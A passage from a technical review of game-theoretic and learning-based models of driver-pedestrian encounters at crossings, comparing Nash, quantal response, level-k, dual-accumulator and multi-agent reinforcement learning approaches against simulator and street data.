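Players who err can still follow a convention. At λ = 1 there is another equilibrium in which one player goes fast 95% of the time and the other almost never does, and a third with the roles swapped. The vehicle still has to infer which equilibrium the pedestrian expects. A single equilibrium remains only when λ is below about 0.05.

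In the mixed Nash equilibrium, raising the pedestrian's crash penalty to 1,000 seconds makes the vehicle more careful but, oddly, leaves her behaviour unchanged. Quantal response can remove this oddity. With that penalty and λ = 0.1, the game has only one equilibrium, in which the pedestrian almost never goes and the vehicle goes fast 57% of the time. Her own penalty now affects her choice directly, because she makes an error much less often when it could lose her 1,000 seconds than when it could lose her 100. At λ = 1, however, the odd equilibrium still exists alongside the two conventions.

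### Reasoning a few steps ahead

Level-k reasoning limits how far players think. A level-0 player doesn't think about the other at all, and here chooses at random. Each higher level chooses the best reply to the level just below:

- Level 1 expects −50 from going fast and −2.5 from slowing down, so it yields.
- Level 2 expects the other player to yield, so it goes.
- Level 3 expects the other player to go, so it yields.

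From there, the levels alternate between going and yielding. A level-2 player and a level-3 player pass without trouble, but two level-2 players collide. Reasoning more steps ahead doesn't necessarily help, since a level-4 player also goes and would hit a level-2 player.

The result of a level-k model depends on what the modeller assumes about level 0. If level-0 players always yield, level 1 goes, level 2 yields, and higher levels keep alternating. In the model of Dang and colleagues, a level-0 vehicle treats the pedestrian as a stationary obstacle. They list applications of level-k to vehicles at roundabouts, lane changes and intersections. They also warn that level-k may predict badly when the other player isn't exactly one level below. Crosato and colleagues describe a related way to train a driving program, with earlier copies of it controlling some of the surrounding vehicles.

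The *cognitive hierarchy* model allows for a mixture of opponents. If f(j) is the share of people at level j, a level-k player believes that the chance of meeting someone at level j is

f(j) / (f(0) + f(1) + … + f(k − 1))

for every j below k, and chooses the best reply to that mixture. Suppose levels 0 and 1 are equally common. A level-2 player then expects the other to go fast 25% of the time, because half the others choose at random and the rest yield. Going fast is worth −25 and slowing down −2.75, so the level-2 player now yields.

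Going is the better choice only when the other player's chance of going is below 3%. A level-2 player therefore yields whenever more than about 6% of the people at lower levels choose at random, and players at higher levels yield too. This prevents the collision between two level-2 players, but leaves nearly everyone waiting for everyone else. Dang and colleagues combine the cognitive hierarchy with quantal response, so their players both make errors and reason only a few steps.

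### Imitation and the weighing of small risks

Evolutionary game theory needs no reasoning about the other player. Strategies that do well become more common, for instance because people copy them. If a share p of pedestrians and a share q of drivers go fast, the standard *replicator equation* for pedestrians is

dp/dt = p(1 − p)(3 − 101q)

The equation for drivers swaps p and q. If slightly more than 3% of drivers go fast, fewer pedestrians go fast over time, which makes going fast more attractive to drivers. The two populations therefore drift away from the mixed equilibrium and towards a convention, either "cars go first" or "pedestrians go first". This is another reason to doubt that the mixed equilibrium describes streets where people have long experience of each other.

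Prospect theory changes how a player values outcomes and probabilities. In its cumulative version, with commonly used parameter values, a loss of x seconds counts as x^0.88. When only one outcome is a loss, a probability p of that loss counts as

w(p) = p^0.69 / (p^0.69 + (1 − p)^0.69)^(1/0.69)

A 1% chance therefore counts as about 4%. The first formula makes a crash seem less bad, since 100 seconds count as only 58, but the second has a larger effect in the opposite direction. In the Chicken table, a player becomes indifferent between the two actions when the other goes fast 1.2% of the time, instead of 3%. People who overweight small risks should therefore be more cautious than players in the Nash solution.

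Chen, Wu and Zhu (2016) combined the two theories to model drivers and pedestrians at mid-block crosswalks without signals. According to Dang and colleagues, this model can reproduce differences in behaviour within a group of pedestrians but has many parameters to fit.

### Deliberation as a calculation

The dual accumulator model describes how a player might arrive at a decision. Golman, Bhatia and Kane introduced it in 2020, and Kalantari, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Driver-Pedestrian Interactions at Unsignalized Crossings Are Not in Line With the Nash Equilibrium*, adapted it to crossings. Each player keeps a running value V for each of their own actions and a running estimate P of what the other will do. At every step of deliberation, player i updates the value of action a:

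V_i(a, t) = (1 − ω) V_i(a, t − 1) + ω Σ P_j(b, t − 1) u_i(a, b)

Here u_i(a, b) is player i's payoff when the other player, j, chooses b, and the sum runs over j's actions. The parameter ω sets how quickly new considerations replace old ones. The values then give new probabilities:

P_i(a, t) = e^(λV_i(a, t)) / Σ e^(λV_i(a′, t))

This time the sum runs over player i's own actions, a′. The calculation stops when the probabilities change by less than 0.001 from one step to the next.

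In the Chicken table, with λ = 0.1, ω = 0.5 and all values starting at zero, each player's probability of going fast starts at 50%, drops to 9% after one step, rises to 19%, and settles at 18%, the quantal response equilibrium from the first table. The point where the values stop changing must be an equilibrium of this kind, because each V then equals the action's expected payoff and the second equation is the logit formula. In this version, ω affects only how many steps the players take, whether they settle at all, and which equilibrium they reach if there are several.

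In the original model, each player instead sampled one of the other's actions at random per step, and old values didn't fade. Kalantari and colleagues report that this model predicted new choices in economic games better than quantal response, level-k and cognitive hierarchy did. That evidence may not carry over to their own version, which takes an average instead of a sample and ends at a quantal response equilibrium.

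### Drivers and pedestrians in linked simulators

To compare this model with the Nash equilibrium, Kalantari and colleagues needed encounters between two humans in which nobody could get hurt, so they linked two simulators at the University of Leeds. The driver sat in a real car cab inside a moving dome, while the pedestrian walked around a 9 by 4 metre room with the street projected on its walls and floor. The driver saw the pedestrian as a cluster of pink spheres. *Modelling vehicle-pedestrian interactions at unsignalised locations employing game-theoretic models* (Kalantari, 2023) describes the set-up in more detail.

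There were 32 pairs, and the two members of a pair never met. The experimenters told both to imagine that they were late for an important meeting but also wanted to stay safe, and reminded them that pedestrians have priority at zebra crossings.

The pedestrian waited behind a bus stop until a tone sounded, then stepped up to the kerb and decided whether to cross. The tone, which the driver couldn't hear, sounded when the car was 3, 4, 5, 6 or 7 seconds from the crossing. Reaching the kerb took about a second, so the models and the rest of this account use gaps of 2 to 6 seconds. Each pair met four times at each gap with a zebra crossing and four times without one. That made 40 encounters per pair and 1,280 in total. The simulators recorded 1,279 of them, and none of those ended in a collision.

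At the zebra crossing, all 32 pedestrians went first when the gap was 4 seconds or more, and nine went first every time. Without the zebra, only three ever went first at a 2-second gap and seven at a 3-second gap, and three never went first. In Kalantari's regression, each extra second multiplied the odds of the pedestrian going first by about 6.4. Removing the zebra had the same effect as shortening the gap by 2.7 seconds.

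### Two payoff tables and five models

The first payoff table is slightly modified from Wu and colleagues (2019). Each cell lists the pedestrian's payoff first. The car's arrival time is t_v, and the pedestrian needs t_p to cross. The perceived risk k is one divided by the number of seconds until the car arrives. The weight a converts time into payoff and shrinks the longer the pedestrian has waited.

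| | Vehicle goes | Vehicle waits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pedestrian goes | −k − a·c·t_p, −k − a·c·t_v | k + a·t_p, k − a·t_v |
| Pedestrian waits | k − a·t_p, k + a·t_v | k − a·t_p, k − a·t_v |

If both go, they have to avoid a collision, for instance by braking suddenly, and the multiplier c accounts for the extra delay. The worst cell therefore represents an awkward near miss, not a crash as bad as 100 seconds of delay. The table is the same with or without a zebra crossing.

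Kalantari and colleagues therefore drew up a second table. At a zebra crossing it is:

| | Vehicle goes | Vehicle waits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pedestrian goes | −k − a·c·t_p, −n·k − a·c·t_v | k + a·t_v, −a(t_v + t_p) |
| Pedestrian waits | −a(t_v + t_p), −n·k + a·t_v | −a·m·t_p, −a·m·t_v |

The multiplier n, which is at least 1, raises the perceived risk for a player who goes without having priority. At an unmarked crossing the vehicle has priority, so k and −n·k swap. The multiplier m discourages both players from waiting.

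Solving each table in two ways, by the mixed Nash equilibrium and by the dual accumulator, gives four game models. The fifth model is a logit with no game in it:

U = β₀ + β₁ × gap + β₂ × waiting time

The pedestrian goes first with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U)), and β₀ has one value for zebra crossings and another for unmarked ones.

### How well the models fitted

The error in the table below is the root mean squared difference between the predicted and observed probabilities of the pedestrian going first. AIC and BIC measure how badly a model fits and add a penalty for each fitted parameter, so lower is better. With this many encounters, BIC's penalty is much larger than AIC's. The figures come from Kalantari.

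| Model | Error, zebra | Error, unmarked | AIC | BIC | Parameters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Second table, dual accumulator | 0.088 | 0.139 | 706 | 1,541 | 162 |
| Logit | 0.150 | 0.195 | 885 | 1,544 | 128 |
| Wu's table, dual accumulator | 0.209 | 0.290 | 1,157 | 1,667 | 99 |
| Wu's table, Nash | 0.262 | 0.339 | 1,284 | 1,778 | 96 |
| Second table, Nash | 0.237 | 0.568 | 1,985 | 2,810 | 160 |

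Kalantari and colleagues report that their best model cut the error by 70% at zebra crossings and 67% at unmarked ones, compared with a baseline that used Wu's payoff table and Nash equilibrium. The reductions calculated from the tabulated error values are 66% and 59%. The improvement is large either way, but it combines the effects of a new payoff table and a new solution method, the dual accumulator. When both models used Wu's table, replacing Nash equilibrium with the dual accumulator cut the error by only 20% and 14%.

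The logit model came second, ahead of both Nash models, although it includes no reasoning about the other player. The best game model had 41% less error than the logit at zebra crossings and 29% less at unmarked ones. The game model also had more parameters, and the two models' BIC scores are nearly equal.

Most of those parameters exist because the researchers fitted the models separately to each pair. The best model has five payoff parameters for each pair, estimated from 40 encounters, plus λ and ω, which all pairs share. With that many parameters, the model could easily fit chance patterns, and the paper describes no test on encounters left out of the fitting. A fairer comparison would fit each model to three of the four repetitions and predict the fourth.

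Kalantari's own regression, using the same 1,279 encounters, did better than any of the five models on both AIC (662) and BIC (709). It assumed that the pairs' general tendencies follow a bell curve, so it needed only nine parameters in all rather than a separate set for each pair. However, it also had extra information, such as age, gender and personality scores.

Unlike a regression, the dual accumulator predicts how long a decision takes. Kalantari and colleagues compared the number of steps in the model with the time pedestrians took to leave the kerb and found a rank correlation of 0.21, which corresponds to less than 5% of the variation in ranks. Most pedestrians set off within one or two seconds, and the model predicted poorly within that range.

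### Why the Nash versions did so badly

An error of 0.568 is remarkably high, since a model that always predicted 50% could not have an error above 0.5. Much of the error comes from the mixed equilibrium, in which each player's probability of going depends on the *other* player's payoffs, as in Chicken. At a zebra crossing, the vehicle gains less by going because it lacks priority, so the pedestrian must go *less* often to keep it indifferent between going and yielding.

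Suppose the gap is 3 seconds, crossing takes 3.5 seconds, a = 0.3, c = 2, and m and n are both 1.2. The formulas then give the pedestrian an 86% chance of going at a zebra crossing and 93% at an unmarked one. Whenever both formulas give valid probabilities, the chance at the unmarked crossing is at least as high as at the zebra, but the participants went more often at the zebra. Kalantari and colleagues acknowledge that the mixed-strategy method uses only the opposing player's payoffs, which they call an inherent limitation.

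The experiment is therefore good evidence against the mixed equilibrium of these two tables, but much weaker evidence against Nash equilibria in general, although the paper's title makes the general claim. The second table can also have a pure Nash equilibrium in which the pedestrian goes first at a zebra crossing and the car goes first elsewhere. The researchers didn't test this equilibrium, which correctly predicts the effect of the zebra crossing.

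Some of the encounters weren't really games either, because a pedestrian who needs 3 to 4 seconds to cross and has a 6-second gap is out of the way before the car arrives. Kalantari suggests that this is why many people crossed at the longer gaps where there was no zebra crossing. A model that only compares times, like the logit, should do well in these encounters.

### The same models on the street

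Kalantari then tested the models on real traffic. Sensors recorded two marked crossings in Leeds for a week each. After a check of the video, 562 encounters between one car and one pedestrian or couple remained. The pedestrians went first in 76% of them.

This time he fitted one set of parameters for everybody, and four of the models now fit almost equally well, with AICs between 367 and 377. The second table with Nash was again the worst, at 459. Wu's table with Nash, the baseline that had done so badly in the simulator, was now marginally ahead of the logit. Both crossings were marked, so it no longer mattered that Wu's table ignores the type of crossing.

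Kalantari also used the parameters from the 32 simulator pairs to predict the street encounters, but none of the models did this well. He points out that waiting time mattered a lot in the simulator, whereas people on the street seldom waited more than 5 seconds, and that the simulator parameters also had to cover unmarked crossings. These explanations are reasonable, but this was the study's only test on new encounters, and a vehicle would face the same problem at each unfamiliar crossing.

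Alsaleh and Sayed (2022) made a similar comparison for cyclists and pedestrians in shared spaces. As Kalantari and colleagues describe it, they trained two versions of a game with many moves, one based on the Nash equilibrium and one on logit quantal response. The quantal response version predicted people's paths more accurately. Alsaleh and Sayed suggest that the Nash equilibrium may fail because it doesn't allow for suboptimal behaviour.

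### Random errors or the wrong payoffs?

Quantal response can fit data better even when people don't make random errors. Suppose a payoff table puts going first 3 seconds ahead of waiting, and 57% of pedestrians go. Quantal response fits this perfectly with λ = 0.1, treating everyone as equally unreliable. But the figure would be the same if 57% of people always went and the other 43% always waited because they dislike walking in front of a moving car, which the table leaves out. Nobody would then have made an error, and λ would only reflect a mistake in the payoffs.

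Multiplying every payoff by ten and dividing λ by ten leaves all the predictions unchanged, so a fitted λ can't show how reliable people are unless something else fixes the size of the payoffs.

Watching the same person several times helps to separate the two explanations. Random errors would make that person's choices inconsistent, while unusual preferences would make them consistently different from other people's. The Leeds simulator study has such data, which show signs of both. Nine pedestrians always went first at the zebra crossing and three never went first without one, which looks like preference, although the drivers they were paired with may also have contributed. Three others crossed less often at some longer gaps than at shorter ones, which looks more like error. The models applied to the street recordings treat each encounter separately, so they can't distinguish a careless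 person from an unusually cautious one.

The two explanations call for different behaviour from a vehicle. If people differ in what they want, the vehicle can learn something about a pedestrian from how they have moved so far, but if people err at random, anyone might step out, and the vehicle needs a safety margin for everybody.

The size of that margin is hard to estimate from ordinary encounters. A pedestrian who knows that the car won't yield has a payoff of −100 for going and −2 for waiting. She steps out about once in 18,000 encounters if λ = 0.1, and about once in 135 if λ = 0.05. But in an everyday choice worth 3 seconds, the model predicts that she picks the better action 57% of the time with λ = 0.1 and 54% with λ = 0.05, so it would take hundreds of observations to tell the two values apart. The calculation also assumes that people make errors less often when the consequences are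 worse, but someone who steps out while looking at a phone hasn't considered the consequences.

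## Searching and learning over continuous actions

Quantal response needs a payoff for every action a player could take. This is easy with two actions, but a car's acceleration can take any value between hard braking and full throttle. Dang and colleagues assign payoffs to only a few accelerations and choose a new set at every step. Other researchers avoid solving the game by having both players learn to choose a speed by practising against each other in simulation.

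### A short list of accelerations

Dang and colleagues posted their framework in 2024, and a journal published it in 2025. The figures here come from the 2024 version.

The first part is a neural network that predicts what a human driver would do. Its training data came from an earlier experiment in which people drove and walked in virtual reality. The network takes the recent speeds, distances and arrival times and outputs one acceleration. The program then draws N more at random from a bell curve centred on that value, and considers only these N + 1 options.

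The options can take any value from −5 to 5 m/s², but most are close to the network's prediction. Suppose the network outputs gentle braking of 0.3 m/s², the bell curve has a standard deviation of 1 m/s², and N is 10. Then there is about a 3% chance that at least one of the ten samples is braking harder than 3 m/s². So the options will rarely include emergency braking unless the network has learned that human drivers would brake hard in that situation. The paper gives neither N nor the standard deviation.

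### Trying out possible futures

To value the options, the program uses *Monte Carlo tree search*, which builds a tree of possible futures by repeating four steps:

1. Select an action to examine further.
2. Add the state it leads to.
3. Play on from there with random actions until the encounter ends or the search reaches a fixed depth.
4. Add the resulting payoff to the running average of every action along the way.

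In the first step, the program picks the action a with the highest score:

Q̄(a) + C√(ln N_s / N_a)

Q̄(a) is the action's average payoff so far, N_s is the number of times the search has visited the current state, and N_a is the number of times it has tried the action there. Suppose that, after 100 visits, gentle braking has an average payoff of 5 from 80 tries and hard braking has an average of 4 from 20. With C = 5, gentle braking scores 6.2 and hard braking 6.4, so the search tries hard braking next, despite its lower average, because it has been tried less often.

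The early averages are crude because they come from random play, in which the car drives arbitrarily after its first move. They improve as the tree grows and the search tries the better actions more often.

### What kind of pedestrian is this?

The program runs this search for both players at each level of reasoning. A level-0 pedestrian treats the car as a stationary obstacle, so she tends to walk. A level-1 pedestrian expects the car to treat her as a stationary obstacle and drive on, so she tends to wait. Quantal response turns the car's average payoffs into probabilities, with one set for meeting a level-0 pedestrian and another for meeting a level-1 pedestrian. The program weights each set by the estimated probability that the pedestrian is at that level, adds the weighted sets together, and carries out the acceleration with the highest total.

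As written, this last step can ignore how bad a crash is. In the original Chicken table, suppose there is a 10% chance that the pedestrian is at level 0 and certain to walk, and a 90% chance that she is at level 1 and certain to wait. The reply to level 0 is to slow down and the reply to level 1 is to go, so the weighted vote favours going by 90% to 10%. But the expected payoff is −10 seconds from going and −2.9 seconds from slowing down. Slowing down is better whenever the chance of a level-0 pedestrian is above 3%, yet the vote favours going until that chance reaches 50%. A player in the standard cognitive hierarchy avoids this by replying to the whole mixture of opponents at once. A longer list of accelerations may soften the problem, but Dang and colleagues don't test for it.

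After each move by the pedestrian, the program updates its probabilities with Bayes' rule:

new probability of level k ∝ old probability of level k × chance that a level-k pedestrian makes this move

If a pedestrian is initially 20% likely to be level 0 and 80% likely to be level 1, and a level-0 pedestrian has a 60% chance of stepping briskly into the road while a level-1 pedestrian has a 5% chance, then observing that step raises the probability of level 0 to 75%.

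The program also updates λ, which most earlier models kept fixed. Suppose λ is equally likely to be 1 or 0.1, and the pedestrian picks an action that is 3 seconds worse than the alternative. She would do so 5% of the time at λ = 1 and 43% of the time at λ = 0.1, so the lower value is now 90% likely. The program does the same with a continuous range of values, using a formula that only requires it to add the chosen action's payoff to a running total and increase a counter. This shortcut is exact only if the payoffs stay the same from step to step, but at a crossing they change as the car approaches.

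### A pedestrian who walks out

Dang and colleagues examine three cases. In one, the car starts 34 metres away at 9.3 metres per second (34 km/h), and the pedestrian is about 2.6 metres to the side of its path. The program estimates that she is probably level 1, and the simulated pedestrian does wait. They then repeat the encounter with a pedestrian scripted to walk out at 1.2 metres per second. In the table, the distances after the first are calculated from the reported speeds.

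| Time | Car's speed | Car's acceleration | Distance left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 s | 9.3 m/s | −0.1 m/s² | 34 m |
| 1.6 s | 9.0 m/s | −3.1 m/s² | 19 m |
| 3.2 s | 4.8 m/s | −1.6 m/s² | 9 m |
| 4.8 s | 2.1 m/s | −1.6 m/s² | 3 m |

The car hardly slows for the first 1.6 seconds, then brakes firmly. The pedestrian leaves the car's path after 3 to 4 seconds, while the car is still 6 to 10 metres away.

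By then the program has raised the probability of level 0 and sharply lowered its estimate of λ. But these are competing explanations of the same behaviour. If the pedestrian is at level 0, walking follows from her reasoning, so it isn't an error. In the remaining case, the car starts 46 metres away. The program rates the pedestrian as level 0 from the outset, and continues to rate her as rational when she walks at 1.2 metres per second. The initial level therefore depends partly on the car's distance, although a person's depth of reasoning shouldn't depend on it.

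This was also a fairly easy emergency, because the car had 34 metres to stop and needed about 16 at most. The program decides every 0.8 seconds. If someone steps out just after a decision, the car travels 7.5 metres before the next one, then needs another 8.7 metres to stop at the braking limit of 5 m/s². Deciding every 0.1 seconds would reduce the total to about 10 metres.

### Ten thousand simulated encounters

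For the main test, Dang and colleagues took the starting conditions of 100 encounters from the virtual-reality experiment and simulated each one 100 times.

| | Human drivers | Program |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Collisions | not given | 0.15% |
| Driver yields | 51% | 75% |
| Average speed | 9.47 m/s | 9.60 m/s |
| Average jerk | 0.897 | 0.843 |
| Average peak acceleration or braking | 2.23 m/s² | 1.87 m/s² |

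Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes, so the program drove slightly more smoothly than people did. It also yielded much more often, yet its average speed was no lower.

A collision rate of 0.15% means about 15 crashes in 10,000 encounters, which would be unacceptable on a street. The paper describes this as slightly higher than the rate in the human data, but its table leaves the human rate blank. Even if the 100 human encounters had no collisions, they would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%.

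The larger problem is that the simulated pedestrian follows the same kind of model the car uses to predict her. The human drivers faced real people, so the two columns differ in both the driver and the pedestrian. The simulated pedestrian has thirteen fixed speeds, and both players move in straight lines. There is only one pedestrian, and Dang and colleagues leave groups to future work. They also didn't test a version with λ held fixed, or a simple braking rule, so it isn't clear how much the game contributes.

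### Learning by playing

In *multi-agent reinforcement learning*, each player has a policy, which is a rule that turns what the player observes into an action. Here the rule is a neural network. The players interact thousands of times in a simulator and receive rewards, for example for arriving and for not crashing. A second network, the *critic*, learns to estimate the total reward that will follow a given action. If the critic estimates a higher reward when the car brakes slightly harder, training shifts the car's policy slightly towards harder braking. The policy can output any number within a range, so the modeller doesn't need to supply a list of speeds.

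This process doesn't compute an equilibrium. If both policies stop changing, each may be a good reply to the other, but perhaps only compared with slightly different policies, as with the fast solvers. The policies may also never settle, as in the blocking game, where one player can always gain by moving again. In Chicken, the players are more likely to settle on a convention, and which one may depend on chance events early in training.

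To check whether a pair of policies is close to an equilibrium, researchers can freeze one policy and train a replacement for the other. If the replacement gets a much higher payoff than the policy it replaced, the pair was not close. Failing to find such a replacement is weaker evidence that the pair was close, because the training may have missed a better policy.

### Limits of sight and movement

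Wang, Dogar and Markkula (2025), in *Realistic pedestrian-driver interaction modelling using multi-agent RL with human perceptual-motor constraints*, used this method to simulate people at a zebra crossing in Leeds. They object that the players in Dang and colleagues' framework see perfectly and can act without physical limits. In their own model, the pedestrian chooses a walking speed and direction, and the driver chooses an acceleration, all from continuous ranges.

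Each player earns 40 points for getting across, loses half a point per second, and loses 40 points for a collision. Because a collision also forfeits the reward for getting across, it is about as bad as 160 seconds of delay. A driver who enters the crossing area without yielding to a nearby pedestrian loses 30 points, equivalent to 60 seconds of delay. Wang and colleagues set these values by hand and fitted only the parameters that describe human limits.

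The limits on vision start from how people judge distance along the ground, by how far below the horizon an object appears. A small error in that angle matters little up close and a lot far away. With an error of 0.01 radians (about half a degree) and eyes 1.6 metres above the ground, the model's formula gives these typical errors for a car approaching almost head-on:

| Distance to the car | Error in judged position |
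| --- | --- |
| 10 m | 0.6 m |
| 20 m | 2.2 m |
| 40 m | 8 m |

The pedestrian's error also grows when she looks away from the car, and is about eight times as large when her gaze is 10 degrees off. She chooses where to look and combines her glimpses into a running estimate of the car's position and speed.

The players' movements are also limited. A pedestrian can change her speed only from one step to the next, and the effort of doing so reduces her reward. A driver's acceleration changes gradually towards the intended value. These limits are stricter for some people than for others, and each player's policy depends on their own limits and the typical limits of the other player.

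Wang and colleagues trained four versions of the model and compared them with 34 real encounters, each 6 seconds long. They also trained a network to imitate the recorded actions. The lack-of-fit score combines measures such as speed, distance and the predicted gap between arrivals, and a lower score means a better fit.

| Model | Lack of fit | Average position error | Position error at the end |
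| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imitation | 3.92 | 5.9 m | 11.5 m |
| No limits | 3.57 | 5.2 m | 11.8 m |
| Limited vision | 3.28 | 4.6 m | 11.4 m |
| Limited movement | 3.19 | 5.6 m | 9.4 m |
| Both limits | 2.42 | 2.9 m | 5.4 m |

Limiting both movement and vision improves the fit by 1.15, more than the sum of their separate effects (0.67). With unlimited movement, pedestrians could dash across without penalty, so they always went first and had little reason to watch the car. With limited movement but perfect vision, the car sometimes went first, but drivers tended to brake early and abruptly. With both limits, drivers braked more gradually, and pedestrians looked towards the oncoming car without being programmed to.

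Even the best version usually let the pedestrian go first in encounters where the real car had gone first. One reason may be the 60-second penalty for not yielding, which is a reasonable way to include the law in the payoffs but evidently overstates the law's influence on some of the drivers in Leeds.

Wang and colleagues compared the models on only 34 encounters, the same ones they used to train the imitation network and fit the human limits. They then repeated the test three times, each time holding back a third of the data, and the models ranked in the same order. This makes it less likely that the best version won only because it had more adjustable parameters. They took the levelling off of rewards as evidence that training had finished. They don't claim to have found an equilibrium, and they report no test with a retrained opponent.

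### Noisy choices or limited bodies?

Both approaches assume bounded rationality. Under quantal response, a player knows the situation but sometimes picks a worse action, while a player with limited sight and movement chooses well given an imprecise view of the road and a body that can't change speed instantly.

The two models therefore predict dangerous mistakes in different situations. In quantal response, the probability of a mistake depends on how much utility the person loses by making it. The perceptual model predicts more mistakes when the car is far away or the pedestrian is looking elsewhere. For a car at 10 metres per second, the errors in the distance table change the estimated arrival time by 0.8 seconds at 40 metres but by 0.06 seconds at 10 metres. A quantal response model would need a different λ for each distance to reproduce that pattern.

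Limits on movement also explain behavior other than errors. In Dang and colleagues' simulation, a pedestrian can go from standing still to full walking speed in a single 0.8-second step, and could in principle stop in the next. Adding noise to her choices would make her movement more erratic, whereas penalizing changes in speed would make it smoother.

The practical advantage of λ is that a vehicle can update one number during an encounter. Wang and colleagues saw each person only once and briefly, so they estimate how limits vary across a population. Their model is better suited to simulating many plausible pedestrians than to recognising a careless one within two steps. The reason for a pedestrian's error also affects what the vehicle should do. Sounding the horn may help someone who hasn't noticed the car, but it does little for someone who has seen it and misjudges her own pace.

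None of these studies compared the two explanations on the same encounters. The Leeds model also allows some noise in choices, because its training method, *soft actor-critic*, rewards policies for keeping some randomness. This leads to choices much like quantal response. Wang and colleagues describe the randomness as small and didn't fit it to people's behavior. A fairer test would fit both kinds of limit to repeated choices by the same people, with good and poor visibility.

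### Practising dangerous encounters

Learned pedestrian models can also help test automated vehicles. Ordinary recordings contain few near misses, so Pu, Xie and colleagues (2026) aimed to generate many of them in *Generating Realistic Safety-Critical Scenarios for Vehicle-Pedestrian Interactions*. Their two learners choose continuous forward and sideways accelerations, so either can swerve as well as brake.

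Training began with 336 real conflicts filmed by drone, in which the two road users were less than 5 seconds from a collision. It continued in CARLA, a driving simulator, where the learned policies took control whenever the time to collision fell below 5 seconds. During training, each player's critic takes both players' actions as input, but each player's policy uses only what that player can observe. Pu and colleagues then generated 198,157 encounters between right-turning cars and pedestrians at two simulated intersections.

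They describe their goal as a Nash equilibrium and treat the levelling off of both reward curves as confirmation that they reached it. Training stopped once the slope of the objective had stayed close to zero for 100 episodes. But as the blocking game showed, a player may still be able to raise its reward by changing what it does, even when the slope is small. The reward in the first stage penalises each player for departing from its own recorded speed. Each can do best by copying the recording, so this reward isn't really a game payoff. Payoffs for colliding and for reaching the goal are added only in the simulator.

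On 67 real conflicts held back from training, the average position error was 7 centimetres. Five earlier models, which the researchers retrained on the same data, had errors between 0.8 and 2.1 metres. The paper doesn't report how many seconds ahead these predictions run, so the 7 centimetres can't be compared with the 2.9 metres in Leeds. Training on the recordings alone brought the error down to 7.8 centimetres, and practice in the simulator reduced it only to 7.2.

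Pu and colleagues also asked 51 people with a background in transport to rate the realism of twelve videos from 1 to 5, and excluded seven raters who seemed inattentive or biased. The generated encounters scored about 4, on average within 0.01 points of the real ones, while those from CARLA's standard controller scored about 2.4. The generated pedestrians yielded more often when cars were close and fast, whereas CARLA's rarely yielded at any distance or speed. The ratings are good evidence that the movements look natural from above, though the videos covered only four scenarios.

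About 8% of encounters still ended in a collision in the final training configuration. That rate may be acceptable in a tool for producing dangerous situations, but the learned driver shouldn't be used to control a vehicle. A company could instead keep the learned pedestrian and train its own vehicle against that model, as Pu and colleagues suggest. Training would then be an ordinary optimisation problem because the pedestrian's policy would no longer change, though the result would be only as good as the pedestrian model.

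### Norms from pairs of people

In *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human—AI coordination*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 96 people play 3,456 crossing games against each other on screens to find out what makes real encounters go well. One player controlled a pedestrian and the other a car. Both moved along straight paths, and the players used keys to speed up or slow down. Each player started with 50 points and lost about 17 for every second spent changing speed. Whoever crossed first gained 50. After a collision, the pedestrian's score was −150 and the car's was −100.

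The researchers compared high-scoring encounters with low-scoring ones and identified three principles:

- *Outcome predictability:* it becomes clear early on who will go first. They measure uncertainty as −Σ p log₂ p over three outcomes (pedestrian first, car first, collision). If each is equally likely, this is 1.58 bits, and if one has a 90% chance and the others 5% each, it is 0.57.
- *Value alignment:* one player presses on while the other gives way. They express each player's behaviour as an angle from 0° (selfish) to 90° (altruistic), and the two angles should add up to about 90°.
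- *Advantage awareness:* the player who is closer or faster at the start goes first, and the car has a slight edge because it loses less in a collision.

The second principle comes close to just describing a successful outcome. The angles come from the players' speeds, so a total near 90° mostly means that one player moved fast and the other slowly. It doesn't show that either cared about the other's score.

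The third is more informative because it is a convention that selects one of Chicken's pure equilibria. When neither player had an advantage in position or speed, the car was still more likely to go first, which is the opposite of what the mixed equilibrium predicts. Players may also have been following their habit of letting cars go first on real streets. The principle could be troubling for a real vehicle, which would be claiming priority because the pedestrian has more to lose, even where the law gives her priority.

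Yang and colleagues wrote the principles into the instructions for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a large language model. The model responds too slowly for live play, so they trained small networks to copy its decisions. Another 24 people then played against these networks in real time. The combined score of person and network was 43% higher than that of the human pairs, and the people's own scores also rose.

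Much of that gain came from avoiding collisions. A simpler set of instructions, which told the model to fear collisions more than it wanted to cross first, produced a combined score about 28% higher than that of the human pairs. The scoring helps explain this, because a pair that avoids a collision totals between 50 and 150 points, while one that collides gets −250. Reducing collisions by 10 percentage points therefore adds 30 to 40 points to the average.

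When a network played against a copy of itself, versions without advantage awareness did worse, because two identical players had no rule for taking different roles. Among networks trained to imitate people, one trained only on the best human encounters did worse than one trained on all of them, probably because its training data had no examples of people recovering from a bad start.

The same study includes a reinforcement learning experiment with only three actions (accelerate, hold speed, slow down) and opponents whose policies stayed fixed. When the learner's reward was based on the task alone, the estimated probability of a collision levelled off at about 15%. With added rewards for following the principles, it fell to about 5%. However, the second version also doubled the penalty on collision risk and rewarded the learner for the other player's expected score, so the experiment can't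 show how much of the improvement came from the principles.
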